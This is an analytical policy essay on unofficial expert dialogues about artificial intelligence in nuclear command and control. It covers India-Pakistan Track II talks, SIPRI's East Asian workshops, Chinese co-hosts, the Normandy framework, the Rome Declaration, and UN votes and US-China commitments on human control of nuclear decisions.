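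According to ThePrint's *India-Pakistan held 3 rounds of Track II talks after Op Sindoor* (2026), Track II meetings had focused for decades on resolving disputes, but after the conflict they became more structured and turned to managing conflict. This shift suits the proposals on AI, because two armies can agree on what to do about a stray drone without agreeing about Kashmir.

News reports about these meetings do not mention AI as a subject, but BASIC has kept technology on its own agenda. Its *Responsibilities and Global Governance in South Asia* describes a project for 2026 to 2029 on crises that spread between domains, such as from cyberspace to conventional fighting. It warns that each government's red lines may become less clear as military activity moves into new areas.

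In June 2026 participants met again in Colombo and Bangkok to discuss how to prevent escalation, according to Daily FT's *India, Pakistan hold backchannel talks in Colombo* (2026). Yousaf's *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (2026) described the Colombo meeting as track 1.5, with serving officials present. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, denied any official participation or support, and said that India takes "no cognisance" of such events and that they "don't hold much value" (The Pioneer, *India has no role in India-Pak track 2 talks*, 2026). Singh's *All Channels to Pak are Currently Closed, No Updates Expected* (2026) reported that all channels to Pakistan were closed.

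Outsiders cannot tell which account of Colombo is right without a list of participants. A government may also deny a connection to talks whose results it reads with interest, since deniability is one reason to hold them unofficially. But Misri's statement makes it harder for the Indian participants to influence policy, because an official who wanted to adopt one of their ideas would now have to justify taking it from a meeting the foreign secretary had dismissed.

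### What experts argued in 2026

Sahar Khan, formerly of the Stimson Center, revisited the Istanbul proposals in a March 2026 commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). She writes that the two countries' armed forces use much more AI than the Colombo paper anticipated. India is connecting automated air defences, surveillance and counter-drone systems. In February 2026, Pakistan's air force completed an exercise in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones.

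Khan worries most about speed. An automated air-defence system may leave an officer only seconds to judge whether a target is real, which makes automation bias more dangerous. Drones add confusion because it may be unclear who launched them, especially if armed groups also use them. If a drone's owner is misidentified, an automated system could respond before anyone corrects the error.

Like the Istanbul participants, Khan wants both governments to affirm human control over nuclear launch. She thinks this is realistic because neither has supported autonomous nuclear decisions, although they disagree about other weapons. Pakistan wants a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, while India prefers flexible rules. On cyberattacks, she suggests an informal understanding to stay away from systems close to nuclear command. Officials could reach one without reopening the 1988 agreement, but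 either side could easily abandon it.

Her other ideas are more specific than those from Istanbul. One is a hotline for drone incidents, with agreed steps for finding out whose drone it was. Another is a "pause-and-verify" rule, under which an automated air-defence system would need a second confirmation before it engaged more targets during an unclear alert. Each military could adopt this rule alone, but a pause is dangerous if the attack is real. A twenty-second pause may be acceptable when one slow drone approaches an empty stretch of border, but not when a cruise missile is heading for an airbase. Indian and Pakistani officers could discuss when a pause is acceptable without revealing how their software works.

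Other researchers doubt that better information will calm a crisis. The paper behind the Belfer Center's Harvard seminar *Strategic Assurance Dilemma* argues that a state using AI learns more about its rival's capabilities but becomes less sure of its intentions. For instance, Indian software might detect that Pakistani launchers have left their base but be unable to determine whether Pakistan is protecting them or preparing to fire. An Indian government that expects the worst would then have more evidence that it could misread as preparation for an attack.

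Topychkanov had been more hopeful in the Colombo volume. He thought AI could help the region's nuclear powers interpret satellite images correctly, and that they might cooperate on aerial monitoring, as European and North American states had done under the Open Skies treaty. The two arguments are compatible if the outcome depends on who sees the information. A country that studies images in secret may only become more suspicious, but if both sides study them together, the images can help one side explain its actions to the other.

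Shared images would not settle every disagreement. In *One Year After Pahalgam*, Pervaiz (2026) compares Indian and Pakistani accounts of May 2025 and argues that the differences matter for what happens next. If each country believes its own firmness ended the fighting, each may expect the other to give way sooner next time. Indian and Pakistani experts could work through the four days of fighting together, comparing what each side saw, what it thought the other intended and when it decided to stop.

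## Including Chinese experts in wider East Asian talks

When Chinese and American experts discuss nuclear weapons without other countries present, China is the weaker side. The Americans ask about China's growing arsenal, and the Chinese ask about American missile defences. *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, describes experts from both countries as very sensitive to changes on the other side and less sensitive to changes on their own.

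Adding experts from other countries changes the discussion. China is a stronger nuclear power than India, so Indians could raise the same concerns about Chinese satellites that the Chinese raise about American ones. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones for protection. Russians share several of China's complaints about the United States. Experts from all these countries, and from Pakistan, attended SIPRI's 2018 workshop in Beijing.

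The volume that Saalman edited a year later has 13 contributors: five Chinese, three South Koreans, two Japanese, two Russians and Saalman, who is American. Ten of them had attended the workshop and developed their presentations further after the discussion, so their chapters may include points that no one made in Beijing. Readers have to rely on Saalman's introduction and conclusion for what was said at the meeting, and these identify some speakers by nationality but not by name. She also translated three of the five Chinese chapters, so English-speaking readers get much of the Chinese side through her.

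No Indian or Pakistani expert wrote a chapter, and Saalman reports no remarks from any, so it is impossible to tell what they added. SIPRI has since published a survey of AI in the nuclear postures and systems of China, India and the United States, intended as a baseline for talks with and among the three.

### The fear of missing an attack

Li Xiang gives the clearest account of what worries Chinese experts. China has a small nuclear force built around mobile missiles that it can hide. Some would probably survive an American attack, and deterrence requires only that an American president cannot be sure of destroying them all, which Li calls "first-strike uncertainty". If AI could work out the launchers' routes, operating patterns and launch sites from satellite images, that uncertainty would disappear. China would have to raise the alert level of its weapons, and both sides would have more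 reason to strike first.

Li cites a 2017 experiment in which University of Missouri researchers trained a program on about 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. In 42 minutes, the program found, with about 90 per cent accuracy, Chinese sites that a person would need nearly 60 hours to find. These sites are fixed, though, whereas a mobile launcher can drive into a tunnel. Image recognition is far better now, which strengthens Li's argument, but a satellite or drone still has to be overhead at the right moment.

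Li also suggests that the weaker nuclear power use AI to hide its mobile missiles, for example with better camouflage and routes planned around the satellites' patterns. This would protect the missiles without putting them on higher alert, so it would be safer for the United States too.

Saalman argues more broadly, from 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books, that American analysts worry mostly about false alarms, while Chinese analysts worry much more about false negatives, in which a real strike goes undetected. That strike could be conventional, and both Chinese and Russian experts mention Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons.

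A warning system that misses fewer attacks usually gives more false alarms. Suppose a program examines 1,000 ambiguous signals a year, none of which is an attack. If it flags one in 1,000, officers get one false alarm a year. If engineers make it more sensitive to catch stealthier missiles and it flags one in 100, officers get ten. A government that mainly fears missing an attack may accept the extra false alarms, and may also automate part of its response to save time.

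Saalman thinks China could move this way, and adds that Chinese technical papers hardly discuss keeping a human in the loop. The last point is weak evidence, because an engineer writing about a drone's data link has little reason to discuss who may order a nuclear strike. Li addresses that question and says people must keep ultimate control.

Two remarks in Beijing give Saalman's argument some support. One Chinese expert called the automation of nuclear response a "fact, rather than a guess", since Russia and the United States were no longer the only countries considering launch on warning. Another said that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first had not changed, but that China would have to take countermeasures in advance if AI helped the United States attack repeatedly and leave China no chance to retaliate. Neither remark establishes Chinese policy, but they show that Chinese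 experts may say things in a closed meeting that would be hard to find in an official document.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, another of the 2019 contributors, has since written about space for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). Jiang (2026) worries about Golden Dome and suggests that Starlink satellites could carry interceptors, lasers or jammers. Because jamming is reversible and hard to trace, a country might use it in a crisis to test its opponent, who could take it for the start of a larger attack. In February 2026, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich was less concerned about Golden Dome. This may be because China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so an imperfect shield could stop a larger share of them.

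### Drones and submarines

Chinese participants in Beijing were particularly concerned about American ships and drones operating around the island chains off China's coast, where they could follow Chinese submarines or even collide with them. Chinese experts also argued that China's nuclear-armed submarines were already vulnerable because they are relatively noisy and the South China Sea is shallow.

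Li describes a worse accident, in which a navy hunting ordinary submarines attacks a nuclear-armed one by mistake. AI could make this more likely by helping navies use more underwater drones in the hunt, which commanders might be unable to call back because communication under water is poor. AI could also reduce the risk by helping navies tell the two kinds of submarine apart.

Saalman writes about Chinese drones in the same waters. China is reportedly developing extra-large underwater vehicles, and its researchers are studying swarms of small drones for anti-submarine warfare. She thinks China could use swarms to track American vessels that may carry nuclear weapons, and perhaps to intercept them. An American captain might not know whether a swarm was watching the ship or attacking it. Each side fears the other's drones, so rules for close encounters would be a good subject for talks. Japan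 and South Korea would have a direct interest in such rules because their ships use these waters.

The chapters on Poseidon show how much it matters to include a range of countries. Poseidon is a Russian underwater drone with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. Vasily Kashin, a Russian, presents it as a way to strengthen Russia's second-strike capability. Two South Koreans, Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, want a ban on such weapons because the reactor would blow up along with the warhead. They estimate that a small reactor running for a year releases about as much energy as a 300-kiloton warhead but leaves radioactive material that lasts much longer. American and Russian strategists talking only to each other could overlook the contamination of other countries' coasts.

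### Disagreements within national groups

A convenor who invites only one Chinese expert may mistake that person's opinion for the Chinese view. The volume's Chinese authors differ on some basic questions. Li expects AI to help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers, partly by making it easier to identify who is responsible. Liu Yangyue is less sure, because a very sophisticated attack now suggests that a government is responsible, since few others have the people and skills to carry one out. If AI gives small groups the same ability, investigators will lose that clue.

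Cai Cuihong compares AI to a "second nuclear weapon" and thinks its effects on stability will be mostly negative. In the same volume, Jiang suspects that people are exaggerating AI's military importance. He argues that humans and their political intentions still decide wars, and that AI may be much better at defeating an opponent than at deterring one. But he agrees that better surveillance could weaken nuclear deterrence.

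Cai also wants to widen the meaning of strategic stability to include conventional forces, cybersecurity, economic dependence and diplomatic influence, among other things. This gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to take part. But a definition this broad would make an agreement very hard to negotiate. American experts might also suspect that China was using it to avoid discussing the size of its arsenal.

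The two Japanese authors disagree about AI that advises leaders. Nishida Michiru ranks military uses of AI from the most offensive to the most defensive. He would restrict the offensive ones, such as AI-enabled nuclear weapons, and encourage the use of AI for early warning and, in moderation, for advising leaders. Arie Koichi, an army officer at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, warns that an AI adviser could make mistakes or be hacked. Even one that worked properly might recommend using nuclear weapons to win a conventional conflict.

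Nishida's ideas also show why a Chinese reader is useful. He regards AI surveillance of nuclear forces as stabilising unless a country combines it with weapons that could destroy those forces. Li would probably answer that the United States already has such weapons. Nishida also discusses a proposal from a RAND Corporation study to keep certain autonomous weapons a minimum distance from each side's mobile missile launchers. To benefit from this rule, China would have to reveal roughly where its launchers are, which would reduce the uncertainty that protects them.

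### What the Russians added

The Russian contributors shared the Chinese fear of American missile defence and conventional strikes, which made it harder to dismiss as peculiar to China. Vadim Kozyulin argues that such technologies, combined with AI, could make a disarming first strike possible. He also describes "strategic time pressure", in which armed forces hand more and more work to software because they cannot keep up without it. He compares this to the stock exchange, where people set priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. Similarly, a future commander might only choose one of several scenarios compiled by AI and press a button.

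Kashin mainly describes what Russia is building and expects AI to advance every kind of military activity, while Kozyulin looks for ways to regulate the technology. Kashin also describes how robots performed in a recent war, which few Chinese experts could do. Russia's Uran-9, an unmanned light tank, had trouble working with other troops, partly because its operators could not see enough of what was happening around it.

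Kozyulin suggests adding armed drones to the Vienna Document, under which European and Central Asian states exchange information about their forces and give notice of certain military activities. East Asian states could then adopt something similar. The idea has merit because notice of a large drone exercise would help neighbours interpret what they see. But such agreements have limits. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain its troop build-up, and Russia did not answer.

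The chapters suggest that talks including both Russian and Chinese experts need not turn into a joint case against the United States. Li's example of dangerous automation is Dead Hand, a Soviet system for retaliating automatically after a nuclear attack. Kashin expects more cooperation with China on AI, but also calls China the main competitor of Russia's arms industry.

Participants are more likely to split into blocs when they discuss where governments should take up the subject. Chinese participants in SIPRI's workshops proposed BRICS or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but American participants doubted that either could get beyond political agendas. Neither group includes the United States, Japan or South Korea. Russian, Chinese and American experts agreed more on using the United Nations. In a 2020 talk published by the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, Saalman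 argued that adding AI to existing unofficial dialogues could prepare for talks among China, Russia and the United States.

### The Korean peninsula and Japan

In 2019 Hwang Ji-Hwan said South Korea was in the early stages of military machine learning. He saw its shortage of data, insufficient cooperation between the armed forces and industry, and slow bureaucracy as obstacles to overcome. But Hwang Il-Soon and Kim wanted countries to avoid AI in weapons while they worked towards an international consensus.

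Su Fei, a Chinese researcher at SIPRI, looked at how the two Koreas could affect each other. South Korea was setting up a drone unit mainly to watch North Korean nuclear and missile sites, but its drones could also attack in swarms. If the unit worked well, North Korea might doubt that its weapons would survive. North Korean researchers had published papers on using neural networks to guide robots and detect computer intrusions. Outside estimates of the number of North Korean drones ranged from 300 to 1,000. Su thought the effect on nuclear risk was still limited because both countries faced technical constraints.

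That judgement quickly became outdated. In APLN's *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, a series of papers from 2025 and 2026, Suon Choi argues that South Korea's rapid integration of AI is transforming the strategic landscape of the peninsula. Salma Malik, also writing for APLN, warns that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation there and wants South Korea to lead the development of regional norms. South Korea has some experience of this, having hosted a summit on responsible military AI in 2024 where about 60 countries endorsed a set of principles, but China did not.

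The Japanese contributors to SIPRI's volume concentrated on China, Russia and the United States and said little about Japan's own military AI. Saalman thought their military and official positions partly explained this focus. Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi's paper for APLN examines how AI is shaping Japan's defence planning and the way its forces manage operational risks.

Japan's plans matter in talks with Chinese experts. Arie points out that AI could help missile defences stop North Korean missiles, but that China and Russia might then fear that the defences could stop theirs too. In a meeting of only Chinese and Americans, an American would have to explain Japan's intentions. A Japanese participant could explain them directly and hear which explanations the Chinese find believable.

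Each APLN paper gives its author's own analysis, so the papers cannot replace such a meeting, but they could help a convenor prepare one. Yuan (2026), for instance, draws on recent articles in Chinese military journals that many foreign participants could not read. The network also surveyed its members, who were most concerned about cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications. Such attacks would be a natural first topic for a regional group, although the network's members are not representative of the region's experts.

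### Working with a Chinese co-host

In 2018 SIPRI worked with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In February 2026 it worked with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which has close ties to the foreign ministry. Partners like these can reach people a European institute would struggle to invite. Chinese officers and government researchers often need permission to meet foreigners, and an invitation from a Chinese institution makes that permission easier to get. These partners can also take the results to officials.

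Chinese institutions can also help produce joint texts. In 2021 the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a joint report on cyberattacks and nuclear command. Jiang cites it in his 2026 paper.

The disadvantage is that a co-host may influence who attends and what they discuss. SIPRI has not published how it and its partners divided these decisions. The participant list for the 2018 Beijing meeting included nobody from Taiwan, although SIPRI listed Taiwan among those represented in Colombo five months later. SIPRI named the South China Sea and the Korean peninsula as subjects of the Beijing exercises, but not the Taiwan Strait. It does not explain these omissions, which are a serious gap in talks on nuclear risk in East Asia. The most plausible explanation is the co-host's influence, because a Chinese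 state institution would be very unlikely to host a Taiwanese expert on such a subject.

The workshop with CACDA on 3 and 4 February 2026 had a narrower subject, threat perceptions, signalling and deterrence in space, and it drew on a different mix of countries. SIPRI lists legal, technical, policy and military experts from China and six NATO members (Canada, Germany, Norway, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States). There were no Japanese or Korean experts to describe how a crisis in space would affect a nearby ally, and no Indian experts to bring up China's own space weapons.

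Russia was also missing from the list, which is notable because the meeting was about space. China and Russia have jointly proposed a treaty against weapons in space, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. A Chinese expert could defend the treaty but could not answer the accusation. The Chinese co-host probably doesn't explain Russia's absence, because Beijing has good relations with Moscow and Russians can travel there easily. SIPRI's priorities, its funding or the choice of subject could explain it.

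A co-host does not necessarily control the results. SIPRI published the 2019 volume itself, including Saalman's argument that Chinese research on hypersonic weapons points to a more offensive strategy. Chinese experts with official connections can also go further than their government. Jiang belongs to CACDA and, according to his APLN biography, has taken part in several track 2 dialogues between China and the United States. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jiang (2026) proposed that the P5 hold a summit on reducing nuclear risks and invite the other nuclear-armed states. He also called for separate bilateral dialogues among China, Russia and the United States to increase nuclear transparency, although a Chinese official had said that China had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks Washington proposed.

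Convenors can limit a co-host's influence by keeping control of publication, holding every second meeting outside China, and agreeing in advance that each partner chooses its own share of the guests. SIPRI presented the East Asian volume in Seoul in February 2020 with Japanese, South Korean, Russian and American authors. It lists no Chinese author on the panel, but Covid had disrupted travel from China by then, so this does not show that Chinese experts would stay away. A later meeting in Seoul could put Taiwan on the agenda, and the convenor would learn which Chinese experts were willing and able to come.

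## Recording the results and carrying them to governments

Most officials who could act on the results of unofficial talks do not attend them, so they depend on the convenor's written record and on someone bringing it to them. The record also has to protect the participants. A Russian or Chinese expert may question official policy in a private session but refuse to sign a document that does so.

### Choosing a form

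Convenors of talks on AI and nuclear weapons have mostly used four forms: a summary, signed papers, a policy framework or a public declaration.

GCSP's accounts of the Normandy meetings are convenors' summaries, which the organisers write without naming speakers or asking anyone to approve the wording. The summaries can therefore include awkward remarks and conflicting views. But officials in Moscow or Paris cannot tell whether experts from their own country supported a recommendation, so they have little reason to act on it.

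Signed papers solve this problem. Pugwash (2026) published a collection for the NPT review conference with essays by the American Steven Miller and the Russian Alexander Nikitin, among others. An official who likes an idea can call its author, and a critic can check what the author argued before. But people write more cautiously than they talk, and an essay does not show how experts from rival countries responded to the idea in discussion. The experts who run the greatest risk at home may not write anything.

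In a policy framework, the organisers turn the discussion into principles and measures that a ministry could work through. They have to choose what to include, so their own preferences get mixed with the participants' views. A public declaration is shorter and relies on prominent supporters to attract attention. Its wording has to suit all of them, so it is usually less specific.

| Form | Example | Candour | Authority | Traceability |
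|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor's summary | GCSP on the Normandy meetings | High, because it names no speakers | Low, because no participant has approved it | Low: the date is clear, but not whose idea it was |
| Signed papers | Pugwash's essays for the NPT conference | Moderate, and lowest for authors at risk at home | Depends on the author | High |
| Policy framework | Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group | Moderate: it can be blunt but tends to hide disagreement | Depends on the organisations | Moderate: the drafters are known, but not who proposed each measure |
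| Public declaration | Rome Declaration | Low | High with the public, uncertain with governments | Moderate: the text is public, but the drafting is not |

Convenors can combine these forms, as SIPRI did when it published signed essays and then a report by its own staff. They can also brief officials privately, which leaves no public record, so published documents probably understate how much reaches governments.

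### UNIDIR's dialogue and the NPT conference

UNIDIR, an autonomous research institute within the United Nations, tried a mixture of these forms. In July 2020 it began an informal dialogue on nuclear deterrence, disarmament and arms control, and it published the findings in 2021. UNIDIR's *Identifying Collaborative Actions to Reduce Today's Nuclear Dangers* lists about 20 participants from 14 countries. Russia, China and India each had two, and the United States had more. None came from France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

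The group included people with opposing views of nuclear weapons. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, had helped bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while Brad Roberts had worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon. Participants endorsed the general agenda and the urgency of dialogue, but not necessarily every recommendation. Officials could therefore see that two well-known Russians and several Americans accepted the same broad direction, but not whether, for instance, the Russian participant Sergey Rogov supported any particular measure.

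The findings mention AI only once, in a list of technologies that future arms control should cover, alongside missile defences, precision conventional weapons, anti-satellite weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities. UNIDIR did not discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), although some of its proposals would apply there. It suggested that the P5 promise not to probe or attack each other's nuclear command systems through computer networks, and that Russia and the United States study together how new military technologies affect stability.

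UNIDIR recommended that the nuclear-armed states affirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It suggested that the P5 could make the statement on their own if the next NPT review conference was postponed again. The conference was postponed, and the five leaders issued the statement on 3 January 2022, within months of the recommendation. They may simply have been extending a principle that the American and Russian presidents had already reaffirmed in June 2021, as UNIDIR noted.

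UNIDIR paid more attention to AI before the 2026 review conference. With the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it organised a series of Swiss-sponsored events to help people understand the issues and the treaty's procedures. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* describes the third event, on what new technologies in nuclear weapon systems mean for the treaty. The European Union funded the project behind it. Such an event can reach diplomats shortly before they negotiate, when they might not read a long report.

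Diplomats could build on some existing language. The draft final document of the 2022 conference called on states to "intensify" regular dialogue on emerging technologies, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, referred to this call in a later working paper posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, Brazil argued that AI in NC3 makes nuclear use more likely, and Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation".

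These efforts were not enough. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. InDepthNews reports that negotiators removed a passage on AI in nuclear command from the draft, and that Russia alone had opposed it in earlier versions. If this account is right, the obstacle was one government's objection rather than a lack of ideas or information, so another briefing for diplomats would probably not have helped. The conference ended without consensus on any document.

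### The Normandy framework

The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group published their framework on 5 February 2025, two months after the last Normandy roundtable. They thank GCSP for hosting roundtables that contributed to the text but do not list it as an author, and no participant signed the framework.

The framework's three principles are human control, explainability and respect for international humanitarian law. Explainability means that operators should be able to understand how an AI system reached a result. The drafters treat transparency between governments as a distant goal because of secrecy and the difficulty of verification.

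They also propose a ban on using AI against another country's nuclear command system. The five governments would promise not to:

- use AI to falsify data about the status or readiness of nuclear forces;
- create or spread corrupted datasets on purpose;
- launch cyberattacks on NC3 or on the channels leaders use in a crisis;
- develop AI that could start a pre-emptive strike by itself because it predicts an attack.

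This ban is the most useful part of the framework, because a president who cannot trust a warning system's data is dangerous to everyone, including the country that corrupted the data. But as with the cyber promise suggested for India and Pakistan, the victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell spying from sabotage. A government could therefore keep its promise and still cause the alarm that the ban is meant to prevent.

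The Future of Life Institute and its partner list more than 20 measures, from ethics committees in each country to a meeting of senior military leaders every two years. Each government would publish its nuclear doctrine and explain AI's role in it. The most ambitious proposal is an intergovernmental agency that would recommend standards for AI in NC3. If governments resisted, the agency could start by organising only joint training.

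The drafters do not say which measures matter most, so a diplomat with only one meeting would have trouble choosing between, for example, proposing a new agency and expanding the glossary. But some of the measures are feasible in almost any political climate, since a government could start auditing its own systems without waiting for its rivals.

The framework describes two ways to begin. In the "bottom-up" approach, officials in the P5 process would put AI on their agenda and work through the issues. In the "top-down" approach, the five leaders would first issue a short statement on human control, following up their January 2022 statement, and then tell their governments to negotiate the details. In April 2026, more than a year later, the P5 process still had no structured discussion of AI, and the five leaders have not made a joint statement on it.

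### The Firebreaks project

The Arms Control Association, the European Leadership Network and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research centre at the University of California, plan to give officials a set of options to choose from rather than a single framework. In *Firebreaks*, the Arms Control Association promises a comprehensive set of specific options for making AI in nuclear operations safer. The project responds to a call from the Carnegie Corporation, which has also funded SIPRI's work on the subject.

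In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) drew on research by the project's coordinator, Xiaodon Liang, and proposed measures that the menu could include. One is a firebreak, an automatic block in a command system that stops any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it. Kimball would also forbid the use of AI to choose targets, both in advance war plans and in wartime revisions. This ban goes further than a firebreak because it covers advice as well as action.

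Some armed forces already depend on AI for related work. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were now integral to its mission, particularly for analysing large amounts of data. An option that conflicts with existing practice will need support from people inside the command who can explain what the command would have to give up.

A menu is easier for a government to accept than a complete framework, because officials can take one measure and ignore the rest. But governments may all choose the least demanding measures. The project's three partners are all American or European, so officials in Moscow and Beijing could also dismiss the menu as a Western list, even if their own specialists would have supported half of it. The European Leadership Network has consulted Russian and Chinese experts on this subject before, and it would make sense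 to do so again before the options are final.

### The laureates' assembly and the Rome Declaration

The assembly of July 2026 was aimed at the public as much as at officials. Pugwash, one of the organising partners, describes it in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders, nuclear specialists and people from the AI industry met from 14 to 16 July on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. They spent the first two days in panels and working groups, and the organisers launched the Rome Declaration on the third.

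More than 200 people took part, according to Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network. The declaration calls for meaningful human control, more time for decisions, crisis communications and fail-safe reviews. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

The word "reckless" probably made the sentence easier to support, but no government thinks its own plans are reckless. Negotiators would have to replace it with a list of forbidden uses, and many of the arguments would start over that list. Gryazin points out that a declaration the laureates adopted in Chicago in 2025 had more specific proposals. Pugwash's consultation in Rome the day before the assembly, with only 20 specialists, also produced more detailed technical ideas.

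Gryazin suggests preparing for a treaty with smaller voluntary steps, modelled on the Vienna Document. Governments could exchange their principles on human control, announce exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree on how to contact each other after an incident involving AI. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which Russia and the United States both belong to, could handle conventional exercises without asking anyone to disclose nuclear secrets.

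The assembly brought together people who seldom share a platform. A photograph in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) shows a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems with Jason Pruet of OpenAI, the Chinese nuclear expert Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, and the Ukrainian human rights lawyer Oleksandra Matviichuk. Nobody on that panel worked in Russia, and Pugwash does not mention Russian participants. Without them, the declaration can put public pressure on Western governments but is unlikely to have much influence in Moscow.

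### What governments have promised, and how they voted

By the middle of 2026, each of the P5 had officially stated its support for human control over nuclear weapons. Russia was the last to do so, and in October 2025 Su and colleagues still listed it among the states without a clear position. In a report for the NPT conference in May 2026, Russia stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and that technological progress does not change this approach. The passage, which Kimball quotes, does not mention AI by name or specify which tasks people must perform.

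In its report for the conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's decision. The Trump administration retained the broad promise that the Biden administration had made in 2022.

The same governments were much less willing to support a common text. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reports that it raised concerns about distorted decisions, malfunctions and unauthorised use. The Arms Control Association calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

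The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

| P5 state | Statement on human control | Vote on the resolution |
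|---|---|---|
| China | Joint statement with the United States, 2024: people control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| France | Joint paper with the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022: people control all actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Against |
| Russia | National report, 2026: human judgement plays a decisive role | Against |
| United Kingdom | Same joint paper as France | Against |
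| United States | National report, 2026: a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |

A government can support human control and still dislike this resolution. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, which is more than China or Russia has promised. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put the principle into practice. Its preamble calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A vote in favour would have encouraged other countries to ask how each nuclear-armed state's command system works.

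The United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", and may have opposed the nuclear resolution for the same reason. France and the United Kingdom did not vote against the broader resolution in committee, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear text.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from India's Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

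This divide was even more obvious a year later, when the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff urged them to demand that the P5 begin technical talks on reducing the risks from AI in nuclear and dual-use systems, and report regularly on progress. The treaty's 75 members called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

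Technical talks are a better demand than another statement of principle, since all five governments have already accepted the principle. But states that reject nuclear weapons have little influence over governments that refuse to attend their meetings. Allies of the United States, and countries with good relations with China or Russia, could raise the subject at meetings those governments do attend.

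### The American and Chinese leaders

The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 is still the clearest joint commitment by two rival nuclear powers. Both governments published accounts of the statement that include the commitment, but it did not lead to sustained talks on what the commitment means in practice.

In his September 2026 editorial, Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to start high-level talks at their summit that month on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapon systems. After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This met part of Kimball's request, but a general dialogue on AI does not have to cover nuclear command.

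The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. If Bessent described it correctly, it is broader than the 2024 commitment because it also covers conventional weapons. It is also much easier to forget or reinterpret because neither side can point to an agreed text.

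In unofficial talks, American and Chinese experts could each write down what they think "involved" requires of an officer who receives a recommendation from an AI system, and then compare their answers. They could give their governments a short list of the differences before officials try to draft a text.

### Testing for influence

Convenors and their funders would naturally like to see official statements as the result of their meetings. Four questions help to tell influence from good timing:

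1. Did the idea appear in the dialogue before a government adopted it?
2. Did the officials who made the decision receive it?
3. Do they credit the dialogue?
4. Was there another likely source?

In December 2023, the Normandy experts proposed that the P5 jointly declare that a human will always remain in the loop. The nearest official result is the statement by Biden and Xi eleven months later.

Only part of the Normandy experts' idea was new. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised human control in 2022, and in 2023 the first draft of the American declaration on military AI invited other governments to make the same promise. The experts added a proposal for a joint declaration by all five governments, which the UN Security Council would endorse. This has not happened. By the experts' next in-person roundtable, in December 2024, the US and Chinese presidents had already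 reached their own agreement, and the Strategic Foresight Group writes that participants discussed how to make it work.

There is no public evidence that the proposal reached the people who drafted the presidents' statement. The convenors consulted the P5 disarmament ambassadors in Geneva, but the consultations with known dates took place in 2022 and early 2023, before the proposal existed. A Chinese or American participant could have passed it on to officials at home, but nobody has published an account of that.

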